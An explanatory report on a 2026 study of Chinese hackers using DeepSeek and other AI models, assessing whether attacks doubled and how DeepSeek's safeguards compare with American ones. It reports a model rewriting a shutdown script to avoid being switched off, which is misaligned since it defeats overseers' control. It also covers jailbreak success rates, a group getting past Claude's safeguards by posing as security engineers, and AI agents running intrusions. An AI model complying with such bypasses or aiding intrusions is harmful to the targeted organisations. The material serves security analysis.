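# Western reactions to the August 2026 study of Chinese hackers using DeepSeek

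## What did the August 2026 study report?

TeamT5, a Taipei company that investigates hacking groups and sells its research, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, Bloomberg reported on 24 August 2026. (Researchers link "state-affiliated" groups to a government with varying confidence.) The groups favoured DeepSeek, a family of AI models from the Chinese company of the same name, though Bloomberg's story also mentions American models.

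### TeamT5 and its customers

TeamT5 sells threat intelligence, which means reports on who is attacking whom, with what tools, and how to spot them. The Japanese trading house ITOCHU (2022) said when it announced an investment in TeamT5 that the firm was founded in 2014 and had about 90 employees. TeamT5 served government agencies, telecoms companies and banks directly, and other security companies used its products. CYBERSEC EXPO's *TeamT5*, an exhibitor's entry for a Taiwanese trade fair, lists clients in the United States, Japan and Taiwan, including high-tech firms and contract electronics manufacturers.

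Much of TeamT5's knowledge comes from responding to break-ins. According to *TeamT5*, a profile of the firm by its Japanese reseller, Macnica, more than 50 researchers analyse attacks and respond to incidents, and their findings go into the firm's files on more than 100 malware families. This work gives TeamT5 a close view of Chinese espionage in the region, though its coverage is best where it has customers.

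TeamT5 has long expected that Beijing is aware of its work, according to Vumetric's *Meet TeamT5, the Taiwanese infosec outfit taking on Beijing* (2023), a repost of an article from The Register. In September 2021, TeamT5 staff found a fake news report accusing the firm of phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal access) against Japan's government and technology companies. TeamT5 has a commercial interest in the threat it describes and a history with the people behind it. Neither makes the finding wrong, and most firms that track state hackers are in a similar position.

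### DeepSeek, open weights and safeguards

DeepSeek became widely known at the start of 2025, when it released a new language model. The Estonian cyber agency, RIA, writes in *Cyber menu 2025* that the model reportedly cost a fraction of what Western equivalents did. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run or alter the models on their own machines. News reports often call such models "open-source".

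A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer can do neither when a hacker runs a downloaded copy. Safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, are also weaker in a downloaded copy. Filters on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to refuse less. DeepSeek also sells access through its own servers, so knowing that a group used DeepSeek does not reveal whether it used those servers or a downloaded copy.

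### The stages of an attack

Break-ins of this kind usually start with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target's systems. The Record described leaked Chinese documents about a cyber exercise in which one team maps the systems on a network, the services they expose and possible ways in. A second team uses the map to choose an entry point and a route through the network.

Attackers often break in with an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Once inside, they try to get from the first machine they control to more valuable ones, which is called lateral movement. A language model can help at each of these stages by sorting scan results, writing code or suggesting the next command. A model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of steps by itself is called an agent, and it can issue some of those commands directly.

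### The finding

The study's central claim, as reported in the trade outlet CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026), is that the number of attacks counted by a security firm more than doubled after the groups began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models in their operations. The groups reportedly used the models to do routine reconnaissance and to develop more sophisticated malware. A before-and-after count cannot by itself establish that the models caused the rise.

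TeamT5 says it obtained scripts and logs showing the hackers' use of AI. These are better evidence than a guess from the style of an attack, because a script can contain the call to a particular model and a log can preserve the request and the reply. But TeamT5 acknowledged that it could not tie every intrusion to a specific AI system. The claim that DeepSeek is the favourite therefore rests partly on cases where the researchers could identify the model and partly on their wider knowledge of what hackers in the region use.

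The finding reached the public through the press. CybersecAsia credits it to "Yahoo and other outlets" and cites no TeamT5 paper. Its article does not give the number of attacks or the period over which that number doubled. The OECD incident database entry *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds no independent support because it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It also carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

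### Four groups

The named cases are more informative than the headline number, because each ties a group to a task.

Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to generate exploit code. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the popular picture of AI hacking. CybersecAsia's account does not specify whether Grimfengxi adapted published exploits to new targets or wrote new ones for undocumented flaws. This missing detail matters more than those in the other cases, because adapting a published exploit is common work that a competent programmer can do without help, while writing one for an undocumented flaw is much harder.

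Huapi attacked the email system of a Taiwanese company with the help of a Chinese model that the researchers believe was DeepSeek. *BlackTech*, an entry in the malware encyclopedia Malpedia, lists Huapi as an alias of BlackTech, an espionage group that operates mainly against Taiwan and sometimes against Japan and Hong Kong, probably to steal technology. MITRE ATT&CK's *BlackTech* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it as a suspected Chinese group active since at least 2013. Its past victims include media, construction, engineering, electronics and financial companies.

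BlackTech was breaking into Taiwanese companies long before language models could help. MITRE ATT&CK records that it wrote its own malicious software, exploited flaws in systems open to the internet, and used legitimate programs already on its victims' machines. An attack on a company's email fits that history well. The group already had the skill, so the model would have added speed or convenience. TeamT5 also knows the group well, having studied its malicious software, according to Macnica. The attribution of the attack to Huapi may therefore be firmer than the identification of the model.

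Teleboyi used DeepSeek for reconnaissance. It gathered about 1,000 IP addresses, the numerical labels that identify machines on the internet, and mapped corporate domains, the named addresses a company uses for its websites, mail and other services. Ordinary scanning tools have done this for decades, and 1,000 addresses is not many. But the case illustrates the routine work covered by the claim, and a rise in volume might come from such work, because an operator who spends less time preparing each target can prepare more of them.

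After breaching a Taiwanese technology firm, Slime22 used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic. The group got around the model's safeguards by posing as cybersecurity engineers. This deception is hard for developers to guard against because companies hire people to test their systems by breaking into them, and these testers need largely the same commands as intruders. A model that refused all those commands would be useless to defenders.

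In two of the four cases, the account names DeepSeek. In a third, DeepSeek is the researchers' best guess, and the fourth involves Claude. The cases show that several groups have used AI at different stages of an attack, but they are too few to show how common this is or to show much about DeepSeek's share of it.

CybersecAsia includes a fifth case in the same list, about an operator who used DeepSeek to target more than 460 systems. That case comes from a separate July report by Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) had covered a Chinese-speaking hacker's use of DeepSeek against Asian organisations more than three weeks before the TeamT5 story appeared.

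### Why DeepSeek?

TeamT5's explanation is that DeepSeek offers hackers the best bargain. Stronger models exist on both sides of the Pacific, and each has a drawback.

According to TeamT5, Western models are still highly sought after, but their stricter safeguards take considerably more effort to bypass, which makes them less attractive for large-scale campaigns. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is more capable than DeepSeek, but hackers find it too expensive to deploy broadly. An open-weight model may be free to download, but running it costs money, and larger models need more of the expensive chips that do the computing. DeepSeek is good enough for the hackers' purposes, cheap enough to use widely and easy to customise.

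The Slime22 case is in slight tension with TeamT5's claim about safeguards, since a false job description was apparently enough to get help from Claude. It does not refute the claim, which is about effort, because a trick that works in one intrusion may fail in the next or get the hacker's account closed. A group that wants to run the same procedure against hundreds of targets has good reason to prefer a model it does not have to persuade each time, even a weaker one.

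TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity among hackers to its combination of price, flexibility and permissiveness. Another open-weight model with the same combination could replace it, and the groups already use a mixture of such models.

### CyCraft's screenshots

The Bloomberg story also covered a discovery by another Taiwanese security firm, CyCraft. The firm had found thousands of screenshots from a start-up of about ten people that made hacking tools and sold them to at least four hacking groups. The start-up used ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, during an attack on a Western think tank.

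TeamT5 describes groups and the tasks they gave to AI, while the screenshots show a supplier at work. A supplier affects any count of AI-assisted groups because its customers can benefit from a model they never use. If a chatbot helps ten people build a better tool, four groups may end up using that tool, and an investigator who examines one of their attacks may find no trace of AI. The discovery neither supports nor contradicts the doubling, which is TeamT5's figure alone, and the model involved was not DeepSeek.

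---

*This note to the editor is not part of the section.* I did not use the NDTV and Deccan Chronicle copies of the Bloomberg story because the researcher left their use for you to confirm, and I saw no confirmation. The section is therefore shorter than you asked, and it lacks Charles Li's words, the record of who commented and most of the CyCraft detail. The CyCraft facts and the sentence on scripts and logs come only from your brief. The notes don't include the result of any search for a TeamT5 publication, so the section does not state that none exists.

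## Did attacks double, and was DeepSeek the cause?

Chinese state-affiliated groups probably attacked more often, but nobody outside TeamT5 can check whether attacks came close to doubling. The evidence that AI caused the rise is weaker, and the evidence that DeepSeek caused it is weaker still. A headline can combine these three claims, but each needs different evidence.

### What the public account leaves out

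NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated copy of the Bloomberg story, does not give the starting count, the length of the period, the definition of an attack, the number of groups or the share of attacks that succeeded.

The starting count matters because a small count can more than double by chance. In an invented example, a firm counts 5 attacks in one period and 11 in the next. If each of those 16 attacks was equally likely to fall in either period, 11 or more would land in the second about one time in ten. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 500 to 1,100. Hacking groups work in campaigns, so real attacks cluster, and small counts vary even more than this calculation suggests.

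The period over which attacks doubled matters just as much. Doubling within three months would be startling, but doubling over three years is growth of about 26% a year, slower than some other firms have reported for Chinese hacking. The Bloomberg story gives no date for when the groups began using AI, and they presumably didn't all begin at once.

"Attack" could mean a deceptive email, a scan, an attempt to use an exploit, a successful break-in, or a months-long campaign that includes all of these. When the group Teleboyi gathered its 1,000 IP addresses, one firm might have logged a thousand events and another none, because it considered reconnaissance a step before an attack. The definition matters because AI reduces the effort each attempt takes. If a group doubles its attempts but its success rate halves, it breaks into as many networks as before.

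If the figure is a total across groups, a single busy group could account for most of it. For example, Indonesia ranked third in the world for detections of state hackers between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The CyberThreat Report* (2026) from the American security company Trellix. One Chinese group, APT40, accounted for 94.3% of the Indonesian detections.

### What a security firm can see

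A security firm can count only the attacks it detects, and it detects them mainly where it has customers. Its count can therefore rise because there are more attacks or because it detects a larger share of them.

In an invented example, Chinese groups carry out 100 attacks in a year and a firm detects 40% of them. The next year the groups carry out 135 attacks, and the firm, which now has more customers and better tools, detects 60%. Its count more than doubles, from 40 to 81, while real attacks rise by 35%.

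TeamT5's share could have changed for ordinary reasons, such as new clients or a new detection product. In recent months it also obtained hackers' scripts and logs. Such files can list targets and tools, which can help analysts find intrusions they would otherwise have missed. If TeamT5 added those intrusions to its count, part of the rise came from better detection, not more attacks. The Bloomberg story does not mention any adjustment for this.

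A firm's count can also understate the growth in attacks. Lee argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that real attacks triple from 100 to 300 while the share a firm detects drops from 60% to 40%. The firm counts 60 attacks and then 120, so it reports that attacks doubled when they actually tripled.

Counts of Chinese attacks also depend on attribution. Analysts link attacks to a group partly by the tools that recur in them. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that was using AI to expand its stock of malware. Uren warned that if other groups do the same, linking attacks this way will get much harder. Attacks that analysts could no longer tie to a Chinese group would then be missing from the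 count.

Trellix is unusually open about these limits. It records a detection when one of its products spots a suspicious file, web address or other sign of an attack, and it warns that detections are not infections. It calls its data a "sample of convenience", meaning it uses the data it can get rather than a random sample. The Bloomberg story has no comparable note on TeamT5's method.

### Other counts of Chinese activity

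Several other organisations have published counts. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reported 2025 results from CrowdStrike, an American security firm that tracks targeted intrusions. Apostol's *Global Cybersecurity Risks Led by State-Sponsored Groups* (2026) covered a review of the same year by Talos, Cisco's security research arm. For 2026, Coker's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reported newer Trellix data, and Park's *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%* (2026) reported a count by the security firm S2W. TechRadar's *Taiwanese infrastructure suffered over 2.5 million Chinese cyberattacks per day in 2025* gave a daily figure from Taiwan's National Security Bureau.

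| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (NTD) | 2025 | Targeted intrusions by China-linked groups | Up 38% |
| Cisco Talos (Apostol) | 2025 | Activity by China-linked groups | Up nearly 75% |
| National Security Bureau (TechRadar) | 2025 | Chinese attacks on Taiwan's critical infrastructure | Up 6%, to 2.63 million a day |
| Trellix | October 2025 to March 2026 | Detections linked to Chinese groups | Up 88%, to over 1.4 million |
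| S2W (Park) | January to June 2026 | Incidents involving North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups | Up 7.5%, from 147 |
| Trellix (Coker) | April to September 2026 | Detections linked to Chinese groups | Down 41.4% |

These figures use very different units, so it would be a mistake to average them or to pick the one closest to TeamT5's. S2W counted about 158 incidents in six months for three countries, while the Taiwanese bureau counts millions of attacks a day for one. A single espionage campaign might be one incident for S2W and thousands of detections for Trellix.

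CrowdStrike's targeted intrusions are also a much narrower category than the attacks in the Taiwanese count. According to the Taipei Times (2026), 21% of the attacks in that count were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests until it slows or stops. These steal nothing, and attackers used them long before language models existed. Focus Taiwan reported that more than half of the attacks in the count were attempts to exploit flaws in hardware and software.

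Of these figures, the fall that Trellix recorded fits TeamT5's claim least well, because it covers the months on either side of the August story. But it does not refute the doubling. The United States and Turkey accounted for about three-quarters of the state-hacker detections in the Trellix data, whereas TeamT5 sees most in and around Taiwan. Chinese groups could have attacked more around Taiwan and less in the countries that dominate Trellix's data. Trellix's researchers also cautioned that the decline might reflect changes in targets, infrastructure or visibility rather than a drop in real activity. Coker gives the example of Weaver Ant, a Chinese group that spent more than four years undetected inside an Asian telecoms company. Still, the fall is evidence against a worldwide doubling that continued through the summer.

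The two Trellix figures also show how much the trend depends on the period chosen. If each compares a half-year with the one before, detections rose 88% and then fell 41.4%, ending only about 10% above their starting level. Someone writing in April would have reported a near-doubling, but by October there would have been little growth to report over the full year.

S2W's count gives little support for a sharp rise either. ChinaTechNews's *Sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%* (2026), a digest of Park's article, attributes 99 incidents to North Korea, up 13.8%. If that rise is also measured against the previous half-year, the combined total for China and Russia went from about 60 incidents to about 59. Chinese incidents could have doubled only if Russian ones had fallen steeply, but the article describes intensified Russian activity early in the year. The numbers are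 small, though, and S2W may see little of what happens inside Taiwanese companies.

The counts for 2025 and the following winter all rose, by 6% to 88%, and the counts for the rest of 2026 are flat or falling. TeamT5's claim that attacks rose fits the earlier figures, but all of those increases are smaller than the "more than double" it claimed.

### Did AI cause the rise?

To show that AI caused the rise, TeamT5 would need to compare groups that adopted AI with groups that did not, over the same months and with the same counting method. If the adopters doubled their attacks while the others stayed level, AI would be the likely cause. The case would be stronger if the groups adopted AI at different times and each one's attacks rose soon after it started. TeamT5 may have data like this, but it has made public only a before-and-after comparison, through Bloomberg. Chinese hacking was already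 growing for other reasons.

At CrowdStrike's rate for 2025, 38% a year, attacks double in a little over two years. At the Talos rate, they double in about 15 months. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) dates DeepSeek's rise to fame to late January 2025, 19 months before the TeamT5 story. Over 19 months, attacks would rise by about 67% at the CrowdStrike rate and about 143% at the Talos rate. Neither figure is a forecast of what TeamT5 should have counted, and both rates may already include some effect of AI. But if TeamT5's period was as long as 19 months, existing growth could account for much or all of a doubling.

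DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused one doubling in Taiwan's own count of Chinese attacks. The daily average was 113% higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to a news-agency report carried by LexisNexis. Since it rose only 6% from 2024 to 2025, it must have doubled between 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known. Hackers could already use other language models in 2024, so AI may still have contributed to the rise.

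Politics may also explain the rise. Trellix attributed the 88% surge it recorded to regional tensions and the war involving Iran, which it thinks Chinese groups exploited while defenders were busy elsewhere. Over the same six months, it recorded a 77% rise in Iranian activity and a 70% rise in Russian activity. Hackers from all three countries became more visible at once, so the most likely explanation is something they share, which could be the war, a change in Trellix's own coverage, or AI tools available to everyone. A shared cause would leave much less of the Chinese increase to be explained by anything specific to Chinese groups.

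Pressure to carry out more attacks could also be partly why the hackers adopted AI. A group ordered to hit more targets has a good reason to look for labour-saving tools. The orders would then cause both its attacks and its use of AI to rise.

AI is still a plausible cause, since quicker preparation lets a group take on more targets. CrowdStrike found that AI has mostly sped up existing techniques, as one would expect if it mainly increased the number of attacks. CrowdStrike also reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in 2025, but that figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rises whenever an established group starts using AI, even if the group attacks no more often than before.

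AI probably contributed something to the rise that TeamT5 counted. The public evidence does not allow even a rough estimate of how much.

### Was it DeepSeek?

Blaming DeepSeek in particular also requires a count of the cases in which investigators identified the model, and some reason to think the groups would have done less with a different one. TeamT5 could not always identify the model. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers", which is a claim about its popularity. The story quotes nobody from TeamT5 crediting DeepSeek alone with the doubling.

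The stronger claim, that DeepSeek caused the doubling, appears in summaries. The OECD database's AI-generated entry says hackers doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek, while the Bloomberg story says only that attacks had doubled "since they began" to use AI.

There is good independent evidence that Chinese hackers use DeepSeek. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Hunt.io, which in June 2026 found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing victims' source code, exploit scripts and the operators' logs. The hackers had used DeepSeek and Claude Code to look for ways past defences, rework exploits and generate phishing pages. They had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan. In October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global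 Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group that combined an AI-driven attack tool called ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model.

In both of these campaigns the hackers used DeepSeek alongside a second model. Even an investigator with complete logs would struggle to tell how many attacks would not have happened without DeepSeek. To show that DeepSeek was the cause, someone would have to compare these hackers' output with that of similar groups using other models, or see what happened when a group lost access to DeepSeek.

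### Why TeamT5's finding still counts

TeamT5 has followed Chinese groups since long before they had language models, so it has a baseline for comparison. The groups it follows include BlackTech, which it calls Huapi. Taiwan's National Security Bureau names BlackTech among the five Chinese groups most active against the island's infrastructure in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. A regional specialist can notice a local change that a global firm's totals hide, and one would expect such a change to appear early in Taiwan.

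The scripts and logs are the strongest part of TeamT5's evidence, and Hunt.io separately found the same kind of material on servers. TeamT5 also disclosed facts that complicate its account, such as one group's use of Claude and the lack of any recorded incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3.

Other firms agree that Chinese groups are using AI more. TrendAI (2026), the business-security arm of the Japanese company Trend Micro, found that state hackers used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. These hackers included China-aligned groups that used AI to improve exploits. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reported similar findings from CrowdStrike and the Russian firm Kaspersky. These findings are about how hackers use AI, and none is a second measurement of the doubling in attacks.

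No named researcher outside TeamT5 appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the figure. The Bloomberg story includes no outside assessment of it, and DeepSeek did not respond to the reporters. TeamT5 could answer most of the doubts by publishing monthly attack counts for each group, the date of the earliest evidence that each group used AI, and the number of networks it was watching at the time. Publishing these would not expose its clients.

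## Are DeepSeek's safeguards weaker than American ones?

Yes, but how much weaker depends on how a hacker runs the model. Recent DeepSeek models refuse nearly every plainly malicious request, but they comply more often than the leading American models when a user tries to get around a refusal. DeepSeek also seems to stop less abuse on its own servers than OpenAI does. Anyone can also download DeepSeek and run it without any supervision, which isn't possible with the main models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

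### Trained refusals and hosted controls

A model's safeguards come in two layers. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a named company's network, and every copy of the model keeps this training. The second layer consists of filters, monitoring and account bans, which work only where a company hosts the model.

These hosted controls matter against hackers because a single request often looks harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that sends a fixed request to Google's Gemini model and receives code for the next stage of the infection. Nothing in the request is malicious by itself, so a model has little reason to refuse it. Google has a better chance of noticing the misuse because it can see the account behind the request and whatever else that account has sent.

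A downloaded copy of a model has only its trained refusals as safeguards, and its user can remove them. If OpenAI learns of a trick that defeats its safeguards, it can change the model on its servers that week. But a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a trick that works on those copies will work indefinitely. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that still circulates widely after its withdrawal.

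DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and as a hosted service, while the strongest American models are available only as hosted services. But American companies publish open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. Comparing Chinese models with American ones is therefore different from comparing downloaded models with hosted ones, though the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

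### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42's report of 30 July 2026 shows in unusual detail how one hacker worked with DeepSeek. The report exists because the hacker's AI agent accidentally started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including settings, target lists, attack scripts and session logs.

The operator speaks Chinese and works from Zhuhai, a city in southern China. Unit 42 describes the operator as an opportunist and draws no link to the Chinese state, so the case does not directly test TeamT5's finding about state-affiliated groups.

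The operator ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model use a computer's command line, and sent it orders over the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May 2026, in which the agent received an initial task and no further human input. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code and found 84 copies of Langflow online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.

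The agent then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program that automates office work. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 copies of n8n in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions. The attack needed an upload form that worked without a login. The agent found no such form, even after scanning more than 50 further systems, and the log ends there.

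The same person also attacked other systems by hand, with ordinary scripts, and did better.

| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | DeepSeek agent | Failed |
| n8n | DeepSeek agent | Failed |
| Citrix NetScaler | Operator | Took data from three organisations |
| Marimo | Operator | Ran commands on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat | Operator | Tried to take control of nine servers |
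| Windows VPN service | Operator | Tried to take control of three systems |

CybersecAsia overstates DeepSeek's role when it describes an operator who used the model to target more than 460 systems, because that figure includes manual as well as automated work. Every confirmed success was manual, and the automated attacks targeted systems inside China. There may have been more victims, because the operator deleted a file listing further targets before Unit 42 could examine it.

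Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks failed narrowly, because they would have breached systems with laxer settings. That is plausible, but a conventional scanner using the same public code could have breached those systems too.

The operator reached DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so the company could have filtered the requests, noticed the pattern and closed the account. Unit 42 reports no sign that it did any of this. The case is less clear evidence about DeepSeek's trained refusals, because Hermes Agent came with a tool for overriding them and Unit 42 doesn't say whether the operator used it.

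By contrast, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. When the attempts continued, the company said, its safety systems flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 had shared its findings. Unit 42 concludes that such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence about American models is limited. The attacks that DeepSeek ran failed, and an American model may have contributed to the ones that succeeded. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Unit 42 could not verify whether Codex helped, because no Codex chat logs survived on the exposed server.

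The case also can't show how Claude would have responded, because the operator's Claude Code history had ten entries, all connection checks and other setup.

### How well do the refusals hold?

Controlled tests are better evidence because they compare how different models respond to the same requests. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

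One of its tests combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In the same evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. This figure measures the danger to people who use DeepSeek, whose agents might obey instructions planted by a stranger. It has little bearing on how much the model helps hackers.

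DeepSeek has released newer models since then. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April but reported only on capability and cost. It next published safeguard results in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus.

For the hacking part of the test, CAISI wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them plainly first, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. It also checked how much relevant detail each reply contained, since a model may agree to help but produce nothing useful. With only 30 requests, a single answer moves a score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

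GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with a jailbreak. CAISI judged the model "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, including DeepSeek's. The ranking was more certain on sensitive biology questions, which GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, but much more often than the American ones.

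The July report also shows how much a refusal can depend on wording. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits, this time without an openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the newer Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting such work either. Hackers don't have to reveal a criminal purpose, so a test made up of openly criminal requests will tend to make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are.

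*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI systems for weaknesses, sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and it refused them all. Three kinds of attack on its safeguards then succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in each field.

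The quickest attack took about 15 minutes of work and the slowest about two and a half hours. One was already public as an attack on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. V4 Pro also kept nearly all its ability in coding, biology and chemistry when its safeguards were bypassed. TeamT5 had said that hackers find Western safeguards take more work to bypass. FAR.AI's figures support the part of that claim about DeepSeek, but the researchers tested no American model alongside it.

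Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found a similar order to CAISI's. This matters because readers might suspect an American agency of wanting to find fault with DeepSeek, and CAISI's announcement of the 2025 results quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying they showed that "American AI dominates". Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports scores on a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Consistently high scores from two companies' models don't show that American models in general resist jailbreaks well.

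Open weights don't explain all of DeepSeek's weakness either. The cloud company Ubicloud ran five safety benchmarks on four models. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.6. Kimi K2.6, which is Chinese and open-weight, scored almost the same as Claude. Ubicloud warns buyers against relying on familiar benchmarks like these, and Kimi K2.6 scored well behind the American models on biology in CAISI's harder tests. Still, the benchmarks suggest that DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro to refuse more reliably and still released its weights.

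### What hosted controls add

CAISI's July comparison doesn't isolate how well DeepSeek trains its models. The agency tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no added filters. The gap it measured therefore reflects differences in both training and filtering.

CAISI designed its tests to match how people run these models when they host them themselves, and it cautioned that tests of the developers' own services might give different results. The tests are well suited to showing what a hacker can get from a downloaded copy, but they are a poor guide to what DeepSeek's own service allows.

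The comparison may also understate the problem with downloaded copies. CAISI tried to get around the refusals only through prompts and did not change the models' parameters, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

FAR.AI's results help answer the question about DeepSeek's service, because the researchers ran all their attacks through it. Any filters DeepSeek had in place in May 2026 made almost no difference to those attacks. The test didn't cover account bans, which might have stopped someone who kept up such attacks for weeks.

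DeepSeek has since released a new version of V4 Pro, dated 13 August, and commissioned an outside assessment of it, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia says that DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the conclusions, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. Commissioning the assessment was a change for DeepSeek, which Transformer had earlier criticised for not being transparent about whether it had safety-tested V3.2.

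Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia's assessment covered 36 evaluations, seven of which tested resistance to attack. Concordia found the new version much safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks as they went.

Concordia also tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which are protective filters outside the model. The guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the field, with the largest gain in biology. Because the underlying model was the same, this test measures the filters' effect more cleanly than any comparison between companies. V4 Pro did as well as comparable open-weight models or better with its guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

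These scores aren't directly comparable to the 94% and 98% from the earlier tests. CAISI and FAR.AI counted how often an attack worked, while Concordia measured how far a safety score dropped, and all three used different requests. Concordia's finding that the new version improved is more useful, because Concordia compared it with the old one on the same tests.

Some of the news about DeepSeek's safety this autumn concerned whether an agent stays under its user's control, which is a different problem from whether it helps hackers. Concordia found that the unguarded model rewrote a shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered similar tests of the newer V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group. A disobedient agent might also hinder a hacker, as happened to the operator in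 Zhuhai.

### Chinese hackers on American models

American safeguards have not stopped Chinese hackers from using American models. TeamT5's own cases include Slime22's use of Claude Code, and CyCraft's screenshots show a supplier of hacking tools using ChatGPT.

Anthropic disclosed a larger campaign in November 2025. A group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Anthropic detected the activity, investigated it and banned the accounts.

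The campaign weakens the case that the risk lies mainly with DeepSeek. The hackers got further with Claude, a closely supervised American model, than the Zhuhai operator's agent got with DeepSeek. They were probably more skilled, and Claude was a stronger model than most at the time, so the difference in outcome has little to do with safeguards. But the campaign shows that a determined group could get sustained help from a model that scored among the best at resisting jailbreaks.

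Google's report describes the same mixture of success and failure. Several Chinese groups used Gemini in the last quarter of 2025. APT31 invented a cover story and had Gemini analyse ways of breaking into specific American targets. APT41 probably used it to speed up work on malicious tools. UNC795, a group that Google places in China, used it several days a week to fix code and do research. UNC795's requests that broke Google's rules triggered the safety systems, and Gemini didn't comply, but the group had already received plenty of ordinary programming help. Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved, and said it had not yet seen any state group gain a breakthrough capability from AI.

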